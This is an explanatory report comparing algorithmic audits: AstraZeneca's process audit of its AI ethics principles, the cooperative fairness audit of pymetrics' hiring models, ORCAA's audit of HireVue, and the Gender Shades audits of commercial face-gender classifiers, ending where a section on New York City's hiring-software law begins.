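Another problem with the risk ratings was that people in different parts of the company had different risks in mind. Many employees in research and development work directly with patients or their data, and they tended to think of harm to patients. Even there, one interviewee often had to remind colleagues with a background in data protection that AI ethics was about more than privacy. Employees on the commercial side, who mostly use analytics software as a sales tool, typically thought of financial or contractual risk.

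Mökander and Floridi consider both views valid, but the difference makes the ratings hard to compare. For example, a company might use software that suggests which doctors a sales representative should visit. A commercial manager might rate it as low risk because the contract with the supplier is sound, while a colleague in research might ask whether patients in poorer areas will hear about a new treatment later than others. An auditor who only checked that the software had a rating would miss this disagreement.

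### Systems bought from suppliers

The auditors had the most trouble with AI that AstraZeneca had not built itself. To check the commitment to robust, inclusive datasets, they asked how teams had collected, cleaned and processed their data. Teams that had trained their own systems could answer, but for systems from outside vendors, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors had a full view of the training data or the vendor's internal processes. One employee, who had tried and failed to get the data for a particular system, told the auditors to ask the external partner.

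This affects a large part of the industry, because companies often buy AI or develop it jointly. AstraZeneca was working with BenevolentAI, a British start-up, on chronic kidney disease, and with the American company GRAIL on early cancer detection. If a company applies its ethical rules only to the systems it builds, managers can avoid the rules by outsourcing a risky project. Mökander and Floridi compare this to "ethics dumping", the practice of moving unethical activities to places with weaker rules.

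They recommend that companies hold the systems they buy to the same requirements as their own, and that auditors review how a company buys its software. AstraZeneca could add ethical criteria to its existing purchasing procedures and to its contracts with research partners. It would need to do this before signing, because a supplier has little reason to open its records after the sale. A large customer like AstraZeneca may be able to insist on this, but many smaller ones cannot.

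The customer can also run its own test cases through a bought-in system and compare the results for different groups of patients, without seeing the training data. This makes technical tests especially useful when a supplier won't share its records, but AstraZeneca's audit included none.

### Asking open questions

The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was "fair" or "robust", rather than giving managers a list of yes-or-no questions. They let managers and developers explain how they had built a system and why. One auditor said that the really rich information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions".

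Mökander and Floridi thought the most fruitful moments came when AstraZeneca's experts and the auditors discussed together how to measure a property of a model, because this made them question their assumptions about what fairness or transparency meant. They conclude that measurements in AI governance should serve mainly to prompt ethical discussion and inform design choices, rather than to decide whether a system is ethical.

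This part of the audit was close to a dialogic review, although the company had commissioned the audit to find out how far it had adopted its principles. There is little evidence that this approach worked better than a checklist. The researchers did not observe a comparable audit with yes-or-no questions, and they themselves judged the meetings "fruitful". They do not link any of these discussions to a change in a particular system. Open questions also make it harder to compare business areas, or one year's audit with the next, because the answers depend on who asks and which points they follow up.

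### Acting because the audit was coming

Some of the clearest changes happened before the auditors reported anything. The prospect of the audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up procedures that would show their compliance. Mökander and Floridi describe the audit as a catalyst for internal change.

Several interviewees also worried that, in preparing, the company was focusing too much on the audit as an event. One felt the need to remind the team that they were not governing AI "because of the audit but to do the right thing". A team preparing for an audit of documents will naturally improve its documents but may leave its systems unchanged. While the audit was under way, about a year after the company published its principles, some parts of the organisation still did not know that the compliance document existed.

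It is also hard to say how much of the change the audit caused. AstraZeneca was introducing the playbook, the review board and the advisory service in the same period, and four full-time staff were promoting them. One employee said that working with the AI ethics and governance team had "pushed me to think about my project in different ways", but this influence came from the team and not necessarily from the audit. The researchers also had no similar, unaudited company to compare with AstraZeneca. Still, a fixed date and an outside visitor plausibly made managers act sooner. If so, a company would probably need to repeat the audit to keep managers' attention.

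### What a process audit can and cannot verify

AstraZeneca's audit was a process audit, and Mökander and Floridi defend that choice. A process audit requires less access to confidential code and data than a technical one. It can also lead to better procedures, which can improve every system the company builds afterwards. They add that people can always understand a technology in terms of its design and intended purpose, even when its inner workings are obscure.

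The system that helps assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial shows the limits of a process audit. A process auditor could establish whether someone had rated the system's risk, whether the review board had examined it, whether the team had documented the data and whether a named person was responsible for it. A missing review would be a real fault that the company could correct. But the auditor could not establish whether the system was placing too many older patients in one arm, because that would require examining the assignments themselves. Knowing what the designers intended would not help much, because the system might not do what they intended.

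Mökander and Floridi accept that process audits cannot verify claims about the effects that autonomous, self-learning systems may have over time. The limitation applies equally to simple systems that never change. The argument about access is also weaker for a commissioned audit than for other audits, because the client can give the auditing firm access to its code and data under a confidentiality agreement. AstraZeneca could have combined the two methods for at least a few of its high-risk systems.

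The case study also did not measure the audit's effect on the behaviour of AI systems. It was designed to observe and describe the difficulties of carrying out an audit. It provides good evidence that people at AstraZeneca talked more about the principles and that business areas developed their own governance, but no evidence that any system became fairer, safer or more accurate. In his thesis, Mökander warns that when people lack a shared understanding of what such audits are, claiming that a system has been audited may give "a false sense of security". In AstraZeneca's case, the accurate claim would be that the company's procedures for AI had been audited.

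### Later practice at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca has continued to build up its AI governance. Its *Sustainability Report 2023* (2024) mentions a company-wide standard on the ethical use of AI and internal committees for data and AI governance. It also describes audits of high-risk suppliers, but these are external manufacturing partners, not software vendors. The company now has a central AI governance function. Its policies and standards apply to AI that the company buys as well as AI that it develops, according to *Oliver Patel*, the OECD's profile of the function's leader. Formally, this closes the gap that the auditors found in 2021, but it does not show whether suppliers have become more willing to share information about their data.

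The business areas have kept their independence. In CDO Magazine's *Should AI Governance Stand on Its Own?* (2025), Brian Dummann, then AstraZeneca's chief data officer, said that no central group decides which AI projects go ahead. A central data office sets standards and has most recently added a process for governing AI risk. Four years after the audit, he said the company was "still evolving how we manage risk and approvals".

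AstraZeneca now has too many AI systems to audit with the methods of 2021. It had about 1,000 active AI pilot projects in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Spending only ten hours on each would take auditors about 10,000 hours, five times what employees spent on the whole 2021 audit.

Some of the newer systems are also agents, which take a series of actions without asking for permission at each step. Domino's *How AstraZeneca governs agentic AI at enterprise scale*, a software vendor's summary of a talk by Dummann, says that AstraZeneca's governance rules assumed one input and one output at a time, and stopped working when agents began to call other agents and access systems on people's behalf. It mentions an internal AI audit, apparently a later one, with "eye-opening results" that it does not describe. AstraZeneca has since moved away from reviewing project by project and built its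 compliance rules into the software platform the agents run on. Dummann advises logging every action an agent takes. Such logs could give auditors the evidence about behaviour that they lacked in 2021, provided that someone outside the teams running the agents examines them.

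## A cooperative audit: university researchers and the hiring firm pymetrics

In the summer of 2020, more than a year before AstraZeneca's audit, four computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston audited pymetrics, an American start-up that sold hiring software. The Northeastern team published its findings, contract and budget, whereas AstraZeneca's auditors remain unnamed and their conclusions private. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a "cooperative audit" in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They believe it may be the first publicly documented fairness audit in which a willing company worked with outside investigators.

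Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. According to a footnote, they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The four auditors, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, wrote a fuller account on their own, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. They removed one section at the company's request because it revealed how pymetrics trained its models.

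### How pymetrics screened applicants

Applicants played twelve computer games based on psychological studies, and a model compared their play with that of the employer's best staff. To build a model for a job, pymetrics typically collected game data from 50 to 100 high-performing employees and looked for features that distinguished them from a sample of past players. The model sorted applicants into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended". In the usual setting, the bottom half were "not recommended".

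If an employer's best performers are mostly white men, such a model may learn to favour white men. The company therefore promised to test every model before release, using a separate group of past players, usually more than 10,000, who had stated their gender and race. Each model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that the lowest group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If a model failed, pymetrics looked for one that passed, and released no model if it found none.

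### What the two sides agreed to examine

The contract, signed in March 2020, limited the audit to that promise. The auditors would check whether every model ready for use had an impact ratio (the lowest pass rate divided by the highest) of at least 0.8, and whether pymetrics held back any model that fell short. Within this scope they chose five questions, which they did not disclose to the company beforehand:

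1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two genders and five racial or ethnic groups?
2. Do the models use gender or race directly?
3. Can bad data get an unfair model past the check?
4. Could a careless or dishonest employee release an unfair model?
5. Does the way pymetrics prepares its data make the check misleading?

The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or of the groups. They also did not examine the yearly checks on models already in use or whether the games predict job performance.

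The audit also did not cover combined groups, such as Black women. Suppose 100 White women, 100 White men, 100 Black women and 100 Black men apply, and a model passes 60 White women, 40 White men, 40 Black women and 60 Black men. Half of each gender and half of each race pass, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0 for both. Yet Black women pass at two-thirds of the rate of White women. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics was interested in studying combined groups. But US regulators do not require this test, and the company could have faced a legal dispute if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations.

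### Access, payment and the right to publish

The auditors spent a day with employees and received internal manuals, source code and eight "notebooks", the working files in which data scientists build a model. One notebook was a blank template and the other seven came from completed projects. Of those seven, pymetrics had picked five at random from the previous six months. One of the seven came with its full data, and the auditors did most of their work on it. They analysed everything on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided. At the end, they watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the code they had read was the code in use.

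The contract between pymetrics and Northeastern University shows what each side secured.

| Matter | What the contract provided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $104,465 to the university in three instalments, whatever the findings | The last instalment was due up to 30 days after the project ended |
| Publication | The university had final editorial control, and pymetrics could not limit circulation | pymetrics could have proprietary information removed |
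| Advance notice | pymetrics saw any publication 30 days ahead and could have its repairs described in it | The company could fix a fault before the public heard of it |
| Use of the report | pymetrics could release the report only whole and unedited | It could announce the audit's existence and purpose in its own words |
| Data | The university had to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's end | The auditors could not rerun their tests later |

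The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, also had to promise not to work for a competitor. *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson's page on the team's work with willing companies, links to that agreement, the contract and the budget, so readers can check the auditors' account of their independence. In one small discrepancy, the report's summary says pymetrics paid "up-front", whereas the contract provides for instalments. The auditors say they had received all the money before they delivered their findings.

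### What the tests found

The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to all seven groups, and the models did not use gender or race as inputs.

The auditors tried to get round the fairness check by acting as a dishonest employer who supplies false data about its best staff, such as invented groups consisting largely of white men. Every route through the code led to the check, so the system either found a model that passed or could not continue. The test was demanding, but less secret than the auditors' general policy implies. They say the company knew only that they might use synthetic data, yet the contract describes this experiment and gives "100% white men" as an example.

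The protection against human error was weaker. The software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the check and uploading an unfair model, and the system that received the models did not test them again. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues judged this a reasonable safeguard, since two people would have to collude to release an unfair model deliberately. They based this on the procedure's design and did not test how often reviewers caught mistakes.

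The fifth question concerned missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than others, and groups often differed in how they played, so the median could misrepresent them. The auditors took players with complete data, deleted some of the values and compared seven methods of restoring them. The company's method performed worst. But when the auditors repeated the fairness check with data completed by the other methods, the model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

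The two accounts differ on whether a better method would have produced a better model, and the paper written with pymetrics presents the original model more favourably. In that paper, the auditors say they could not find a model that beat the original on fairness or predictive performance, and they omit the results "for brevity". In their own report, they call one alternative the "fairest" model overall, although it recognised only 68% of strong performers, against 75% for the original. Another was about as fair as the original and recognised 77%. The differences are small, and the auditors warn that they may not hold for other data.

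The auditors could not establish whether the past players used in the fairness check resembled the people who would apply for a given job. They took some reassurance from the company's own studies and from its promise to retest models on real applicants and withdraw any that failed. However, the auditors had agreed not to audit those later tests.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had "passed the audit", subject to the stated limits. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which compares this audit with HireVue's, criticises the auditors for not disclosing bias statistics for finished models. They did chart the impact ratio of the one model they studied closely, but gave none for the other six. The finding is therefore mainly about a procedure, and it covers only the standard version, not those customised for some employers.

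### The company's money

Wilson and colleagues accept that being paid by pymetrics, the company they were auditing, raises legitimate concerns about their objectivity. But they argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and much of the work would fall on unpaid graduate students. They took advice from other academics and accepted the money as a grant to the university, which added a layer of institutional oversight.

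These precautions address the crudest form of influence, a company withholding the fee after a bad result. They do less to limit the influence of possible future grants or of the company's freedom to choose its auditor. Brookings points out that the academics had other means of support, while a consulting firm depends on selling audits. This probably made it easier for the academics to insist on good terms.

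The paper appeared at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, where industry influence was already contentious. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) has pymetrics and "conflict of interest" among its keywords. Young, Katell and Krafft call on the conference to go beyond individual disclosure of funding in managing such conflicts, and to make room for advocates who can speak directly about harm from algorithms. In a survey reported in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one participant wanted the conference to make clear that it "is not an auditing organization". Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and here the co-authorship is harder to defend than the grant, because the auditors had already written their own report and could have submitted that alone.

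### Whether the games predict anything

The second objection concerns the audit's scope, because a hiring tool can satisfy the four-fifths rule without predicting job performance. A lottery, for example, would satisfy the rule over many applicants. If the games don't predict job performance, the software rejects people for no good reason, even if it rejects similar proportions of each group. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, propose that auditors of hiring tools should reveal the assumptions that are supposed to justify the tools.

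Wilson and colleagues answer that, as computer scientists, they were not competent to judge the games. They saw a confidential presentation of validation studies and urged pymetrics to publish the results. Their reply is honest, but a team that included an occupational psychologist could have covered the question. In April 2022, Polli said a validation study was under review for publication, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

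The fairness check covered only gender and race, so it also left out disabled applicants, although the games had options for players with colour-blindness or dyslexia. The Walrus article *Companies Are Outsourcing Job Interviews to AI. What Could Go Wrong?* recounts the journalist Hilke Schellmann's argument that disabled people are under-represented in many companies, so a model trained on successful employees has little data about them.

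### HireVue's audit

HireVue, a larger American company, sold software that scored recorded job interviews. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, which carried out its audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that the auditors examined one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, including recent graduates. Algorithms scored candidates on qualities such as teamwork and adaptability, then ranked them. The highest-ranked went on to an interview, the lowest were rejected and a human reviewed the rest.

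The auditors read HireVue's documents and spoke to staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. They then sorted the concerns by urgency and agreed a list of tasks with the company. They did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), although HireVue said it had not restricted their access.

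The HireVue audit was closer to a dialogic review than the pymetrics audit was, and it revealed a problem that a test of pass rates might have missed. HireVue sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little for the algorithm to score. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know".

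Critics mostly objected to how HireVue used the report. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the audited case "representative". ORCAA had written that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case, and that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took, and the company pointed out that its press release had specified the scenario.

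HireVue also controlled access to the report. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), posted on the auditing firm's own website, sent readers to HireVue to download it. HireVue described the report as publicly available, but Brookings found that the company had put it behind a nondisclosure agreement. O'Neil, who was best placed to correct a misleading description of the audit, told The Markup that she could not comment on it.

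### What the companies changed

ORCAA listed the status of each task, which shows which changes came after the audit. HireVue had since begun to score short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often it set aside candidates from different groups. It had also made its scores less sensitive to the choice between synonyms, given candidates clearer instructions and offered students free practice. A study of accents was under way. ORCAA relied on the company's account of all this without checking it. It also did not report how candidates with short answers fared, and some of them may have received a low automatic score instead of a human review.

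The best-known change, HireVue's decision to drop the analysis of candidates' faces, was not a result of the audit. ORCAA records that the company had begun to phase out visual features before the audit. HireVue announced the decision in January 2021, on the same day it released the report, and Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) covered the two together. HR Brew reports that HireVue later had a second firm assess the validity of its platform, a question the Northeastern team left out.

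Neither the paper nor the report records any change to pymetrics' product. The auditors had found no breach of the rule, so the company didn't have to fix anything, and its software stayed in use. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats the case as an example of accountability, partly because pymetrics had the chance to update its system before facing any sanction. The audit also became useful publicity. Polli cited it in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* while welcoming New York City's law on hiring software.

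Harver, another hiring company, later bought pymetrics. In a white paper on Harver's website, pymetrics (2023) still promises to "proactively debias" each algorithm. The 2020 audit isn't evidence that pymetrics keeps this promise, because the auditors said that their findings did not extend to later products.

### Terms for a credible cooperative audit

HireVue's case shows why auditors need the right to discuss their findings publicly as well as publish them. The Northeastern team could discuss anything except pymetrics's code, data and internal manuals, so it could have contradicted a misleading press release. The requirement that pymetrics release the report in full was also valuable, since HireVue's trouble began with a favourable sentence quoted without its qualifications.

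The 30-day notice is more debatable. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review the results before publication. Wilson and colleagues borrowed the notice period from computer security, where researchers give a company time to repair a fault before they reveal it. Without a concession like this, few companies may agree to an audit. O'Neil said she most often lost work because lawyers feared that an audit would uncover a problem the company could not fix. A notice period seems acceptable if the auditors remain free to publish the original fault along with the repair, as they were here.

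Audit contracts should set stricter terms for choosing evidence than the pymetrics contract did. Pymetrics drew the random sample of notebooks itself, and the auditors assumed it was acting in good faith. Brookings recommends that auditors generally avoid this assumption and look for signs of manipulation. For example, auditors could ask for a full list of projects and draw the sample themselves.

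A more recent cooperative audit had better payment terms because the audited organization paid no fee. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, as part of a research project funded by the European Union. Wilson and colleagues also had a public grant, from the US National Science Foundation, for part of their research, but they took a fee from pymetrics as well. The researchers in Barcelona still needed the agency's consent for access.

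## An uninvited audit: Gender Shades and its follow-up

Wilson and colleagues could audit pymetrics only because the company agreed. An uninvited audit doesn't need the company's agreement, but the auditors have only the access any customer has. Buolamwini and Gebru used that access in *Gender Shades* (2018) to test three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female. The products were made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++.

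Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT. In MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, she traces the idea to an art installation that followed people's head movements with commercial face-tracking software. The software worked so poorly for darker-skinned users that her team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate it. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photos of herself to several programs. Some found no face, and the rest got her gender wrong. Timnit Gebru, the other auditor, who later co-led Google's Ethical AI team, did the work as a student at Stanford. By the time the paper came out, she had joined the research division of Microsoft, one of the companies audited.

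None of the three companies had published accuracy figures for its gender labels on a standard test, and Megvii's terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The auditors had no accuracy claims to check, so they used their own criterion, that a product should work about equally well for different groups.

### A balanced set of photographs

Researchers usually test such software on a fixed collection of photos, called a benchmark. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing benchmarks and found that lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one, a US government set called IJB-A, and 86% of the other. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

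Gender Shades therefore built its own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the six countries together cover a wide range of skin tones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the dataset, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

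The auditors labelled skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades of skin. A dermatologist assigned every face one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The auditors counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is coarse for dark skin, since three of its six types can describe people seen as white. The auditors inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only the two categories the products offered.

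In April and May 2017 they sent the photos to each product through its application programming interface (API), which lets outside developers use a company's software, so they looked like any other developer to the companies.

### What an average can hide

Microsoft's software mislabelled 6.3% of all the faces, Megvii's 10.0% and IBM's 12.1%. The error rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

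The overall figure depends heavily on who is in the photos. The table applies Microsoft's four error rates to 1,000 people, first in the proportions of the new benchmark and then in those of IJB-A.

| Group | Error rate | People, new benchmark | Errors | People, IJB-A mix | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 213 | 44 | 44 | 9 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 250 | 15 | 160 | 10 |
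| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 233 | 4 | 202 | 3 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 303 | 0 | 594 | 0 |
| Total errors | | | 63 | | 22 |

With the IJB-A mix, Microsoft could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97.8%, and customers would not know that the software misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Reporting the results by gender or skin type alone would help only partly. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, both far below its rate for darker-skinned women. Results also varied within that group. MIT News reports that two of the systems misclassified more than 46% of the women with the darkest skin type, close to the error rate expected from random guessing.

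Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality did not fully account for the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the auditors looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were of high quality and the legislators' skin tones varied most. There, Microsoft's software made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The auditors did not blame skin colour alone, because darker skin may go together with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data.

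### Notice, publication and a second test

On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent their paper to the three companies with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru presented them at a conference two weeks later. The companies had 52 days to prepare, compared with the 30 that pymetrics secured by contract. Both arrangements follow the computer security practice of giving companies notice before publication.

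All three released new versions, IBM 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photos to find out what had changed (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not named. They chose Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos, a small American firm, because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

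| Company | Named in February 2018 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst groups, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

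The benchmark contains about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's software went from mislabelling about 56 of them to about four. The named companies all improved on this group without getting worse results elsewhere. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and their error rates for lighter-skinned men, which were already almost zero, stayed about the same. But darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at all five companies.

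### Whether naming caused the change

Raji and Buolamwini attribute the improvement to the audit. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos supports part of this claim. If face software had been getting better everywhere, a company with Amazon's resources should have had similar results by August 2018, but it did not. Kairos's chief executive knew about the problem and had written about it, yet the company's product still misclassified more than one in five darker-skinned women.

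The effect of naming could be estimated by subtracting the improvement at unnamed companies from the improvement at named ones, but nobody tested the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017. Random guessing would mislabel half of all darker-skinned women, so if Amazon's software was no worse than guessing in 2017, it improved by at most 19 points. Microsoft improved by 19 points and IBM by 18, so the figures cannot rule out that naming made no difference to those two. However, Amazon's software would have had to start at the level of random guessing, which is unlikely because the worst of the three audited products had an error rate of 35%. Megvii's improvement of 30 points exceeds the limit for Amazon.

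IBM's case has another explanation. Ruchir Puri, an IBM executive, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight to nine months, so the work began around the time of the original test, about half a year before the auditors sent their notice. "The model isn't specifically a response to her paper," Puri said, though IBM had used Buolamwini's questions and benchmark to check it.

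The comparison also cannot separate the effect of public naming from that of private notice, because the same three companies received both. Microsoft and Megvii released their updates more than four months after the newspaper story, which is consistent with an effect of publicity but also with repairs that began after the private notice and took half a year. The comparison covers only five companies, which the researchers did not choose at random, and Buolamwini was measuring the influence of her own audit.

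A company might also have tuned its software to the test. The auditors had not shared the photo set, but the paper gave enough detail for anyone to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, and IBM made its own version. A later test makes this explanation less likely, at least for Microsoft. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), a paper mainly about the dangers of audits, reports an October 2019 test of several products on photos of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. Microsoft's gender labels were almost perfect, with a gap of 0.25 points between the best and worst groups. Amazon's gap was 0.5 points. Clarifai, an American company that no earlier audit had named, had a gap of 19.1 points.

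The celebrity test strengthens the case for naming, but again nobody knows how Clarifai performed earlier. The test also uses photos of famous people, whose pictures may well be in the training data. Most likely, the audit showed companies a fault they could fix within months and gave them a reason to fix it sooner, though how much sooner is unknown.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the follow-up the day after it became public. Matt Wood of Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, made three main objections in a January 2019 blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

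Wood wrote that the researchers had tested an outdated version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. This doesn't make the August result wrong, because customers were using that version at the time. But it does make the improvements harder to attribute to the paper, since they would have come before it named Amazon. By that November, though, the American Civil Liberties Union had publicised its own test, in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police photos.

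Wood also complained that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold. Such software attaches a confidence score to each answer, and a user can discard answers below a chosen level. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the benchmark, against the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured, because IBM counted only answers with a confidence of at least 99%. But a high threshold can conceal a disparity. In the 2017 test, IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so discarding uncertain answers would remove more of them from the count, and a customer would get no usable answer for those faces. A fair report would give both the error rate and the share of faces left out for each group. Diakopoulos points out that companies have less room to contest an audit when auditors are clear about thresholds and limitations.

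The third objection was that labelling gender is a different task from face recognition, which matches a photo to a particular person and is the task that matters to police. Wood was right that error rates on one task don't measure error rates on the other. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found a similar problem in face recognition when it tested 189 algorithms in 2019. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

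Amazon said its own test on more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference in accuracy among six ethnic groups. The post gives no error rates for any group and does not break down the results by ethnicity and gender together, the comparison that had exposed the fault. Buolamwini said she had not expected such a hostile reaction, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). A group of AI researchers defended her work, and MIT Technology Review reported on an open letter in which researchers from companies and universities asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police.

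### Companies that limited or withdrew their products

The companies later went beyond fixing gender labels and restricted or withdrew their products. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from its public API, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after being named in the follow-up. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until the US had a federal law on the technology.

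Mass protests against racism in American policing are a more obvious trigger for the three announcements than Gender Shades, although some journalists credited the audit with IBM's exit. All three announcements came within weeks of one another, during the protests and more than two years after the audit. Gender Shades had still supplied evidence to campaigners, including Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling to police.

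These decisions were also closer to what Buolamwini wanted than improved accuracy. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), a statement to a US House committee, she asked Congress to halt police adoption of face recognition until there were rules for it. She argued that governments and advertisers could abuse such tools however accurate they were. Making a product recognise everyone equally well also makes it better at tracking them. An audit that measures only error rates does not address this objection, but a company that passes can still use the result to answer it.

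### The auditors' own warnings

In *Saving Face*, Buolamwini, Gebru, Raji and three colleagues set out five ethical concerns about audits like theirs. They wrote it partly because several US bills proposed making such audits a condition for approving face software.

They worried first about scope, since companies seem to fix what auditors measure and little else. On the celebrity photos, Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed the gap in gender labels, but their gaps in estimating age were about 29 points, and accuracy was again lowest for darker-skinned women. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because estimating age is harder than labelling gender, which leaves more room for a gap, and the groups in the photo set differed in average age. Clarifai, which nobody had audited, also had a smaller age gap than either company. A narrow audit can also make a task seem respectable when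 perhaps no company should offer it. Gender labels, for example, misdescribe many transgender and non-binary people even when the software works as designed.

The second concern is that testing a product's outputs does not show how the company built it, which is a reason to combine outside tests with internal audits. Raji and colleagues looked at the lists of celebrities that two of the products could name. About 75% of those on Clarifai's list were white and 8% were Black, compared with 37% and 21% on Microsoft's. Measuring accuracy on a balanced set of 80 celebrities would not have shown whom the developers had left out.

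The remaining three concerns are conflicts between things an auditor wants:

- Representation conflicts with privacy. To test software on a neglected group, someone has to collect more of that group's faces. IBM responded to Gender Shades by assembling a large, diverse set of faces from the photo site Flickr, without the consent of the people in the pictures. The researchers' own celebrities had not consented either.
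- Measuring fairness between groups means sorting people into groups, and the categories are always cruder than the people. A company can also equalise results across gender and skin colour while its software still does badly at some ages, for example by improving accuracy only for older darker-skinned men.
- Openness about the test helps readers to interpret it and puts pressure on the company, but it also lets the company train on the test photos. Naming can lead a company to close off access, as IBM and Kairos did. Developers then stop using a flawed product, but auditors can no longer examine it, even if large customers still have it.

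Raji and colleagues conclude that such an audit can justify halting a product but not releasing one. A 30-point gap on a balanced set of portraits proves that something is wrong, but a gap of zero shows only that the product did well at one task on a few hundred or a few thousand photos.

### How face software is tested now

The error rates from 2017 to 2019 no longer describe current products, since the companies have replaced or withdrawn the versions tested. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire gender labels from its face software, along with features that infer age and emotion. Amazon still offers gender labels. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* list gender among the attributes that its software returns for a face, each with a confidence score.

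NIST now runs the main regular tests. Developers submit their software voluntarily, and NIST tries it on large collections of government photos that the developers have not seen, so tuning to the test is much harder than it was with the photos of parliamentarians. NIST tests face matching separately from the analysis of facial features. In 2024 it published results for six programs that estimate age, a task that has become more important because websites use it to keep children out. On one set of visa photos, the average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years for the best program a decade earlier. Errors were still almost always larger for women than for men.

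Voluntary testing leaves out products that their makers don't submit. In 2019 AWS said that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's systems, though it offered to work with NIST on a solution. An uninvited auditor can still test such a product by sending photos through its API, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, as long as the company sells access to the public.

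## An audit required by law: New York City's rule on hiring software

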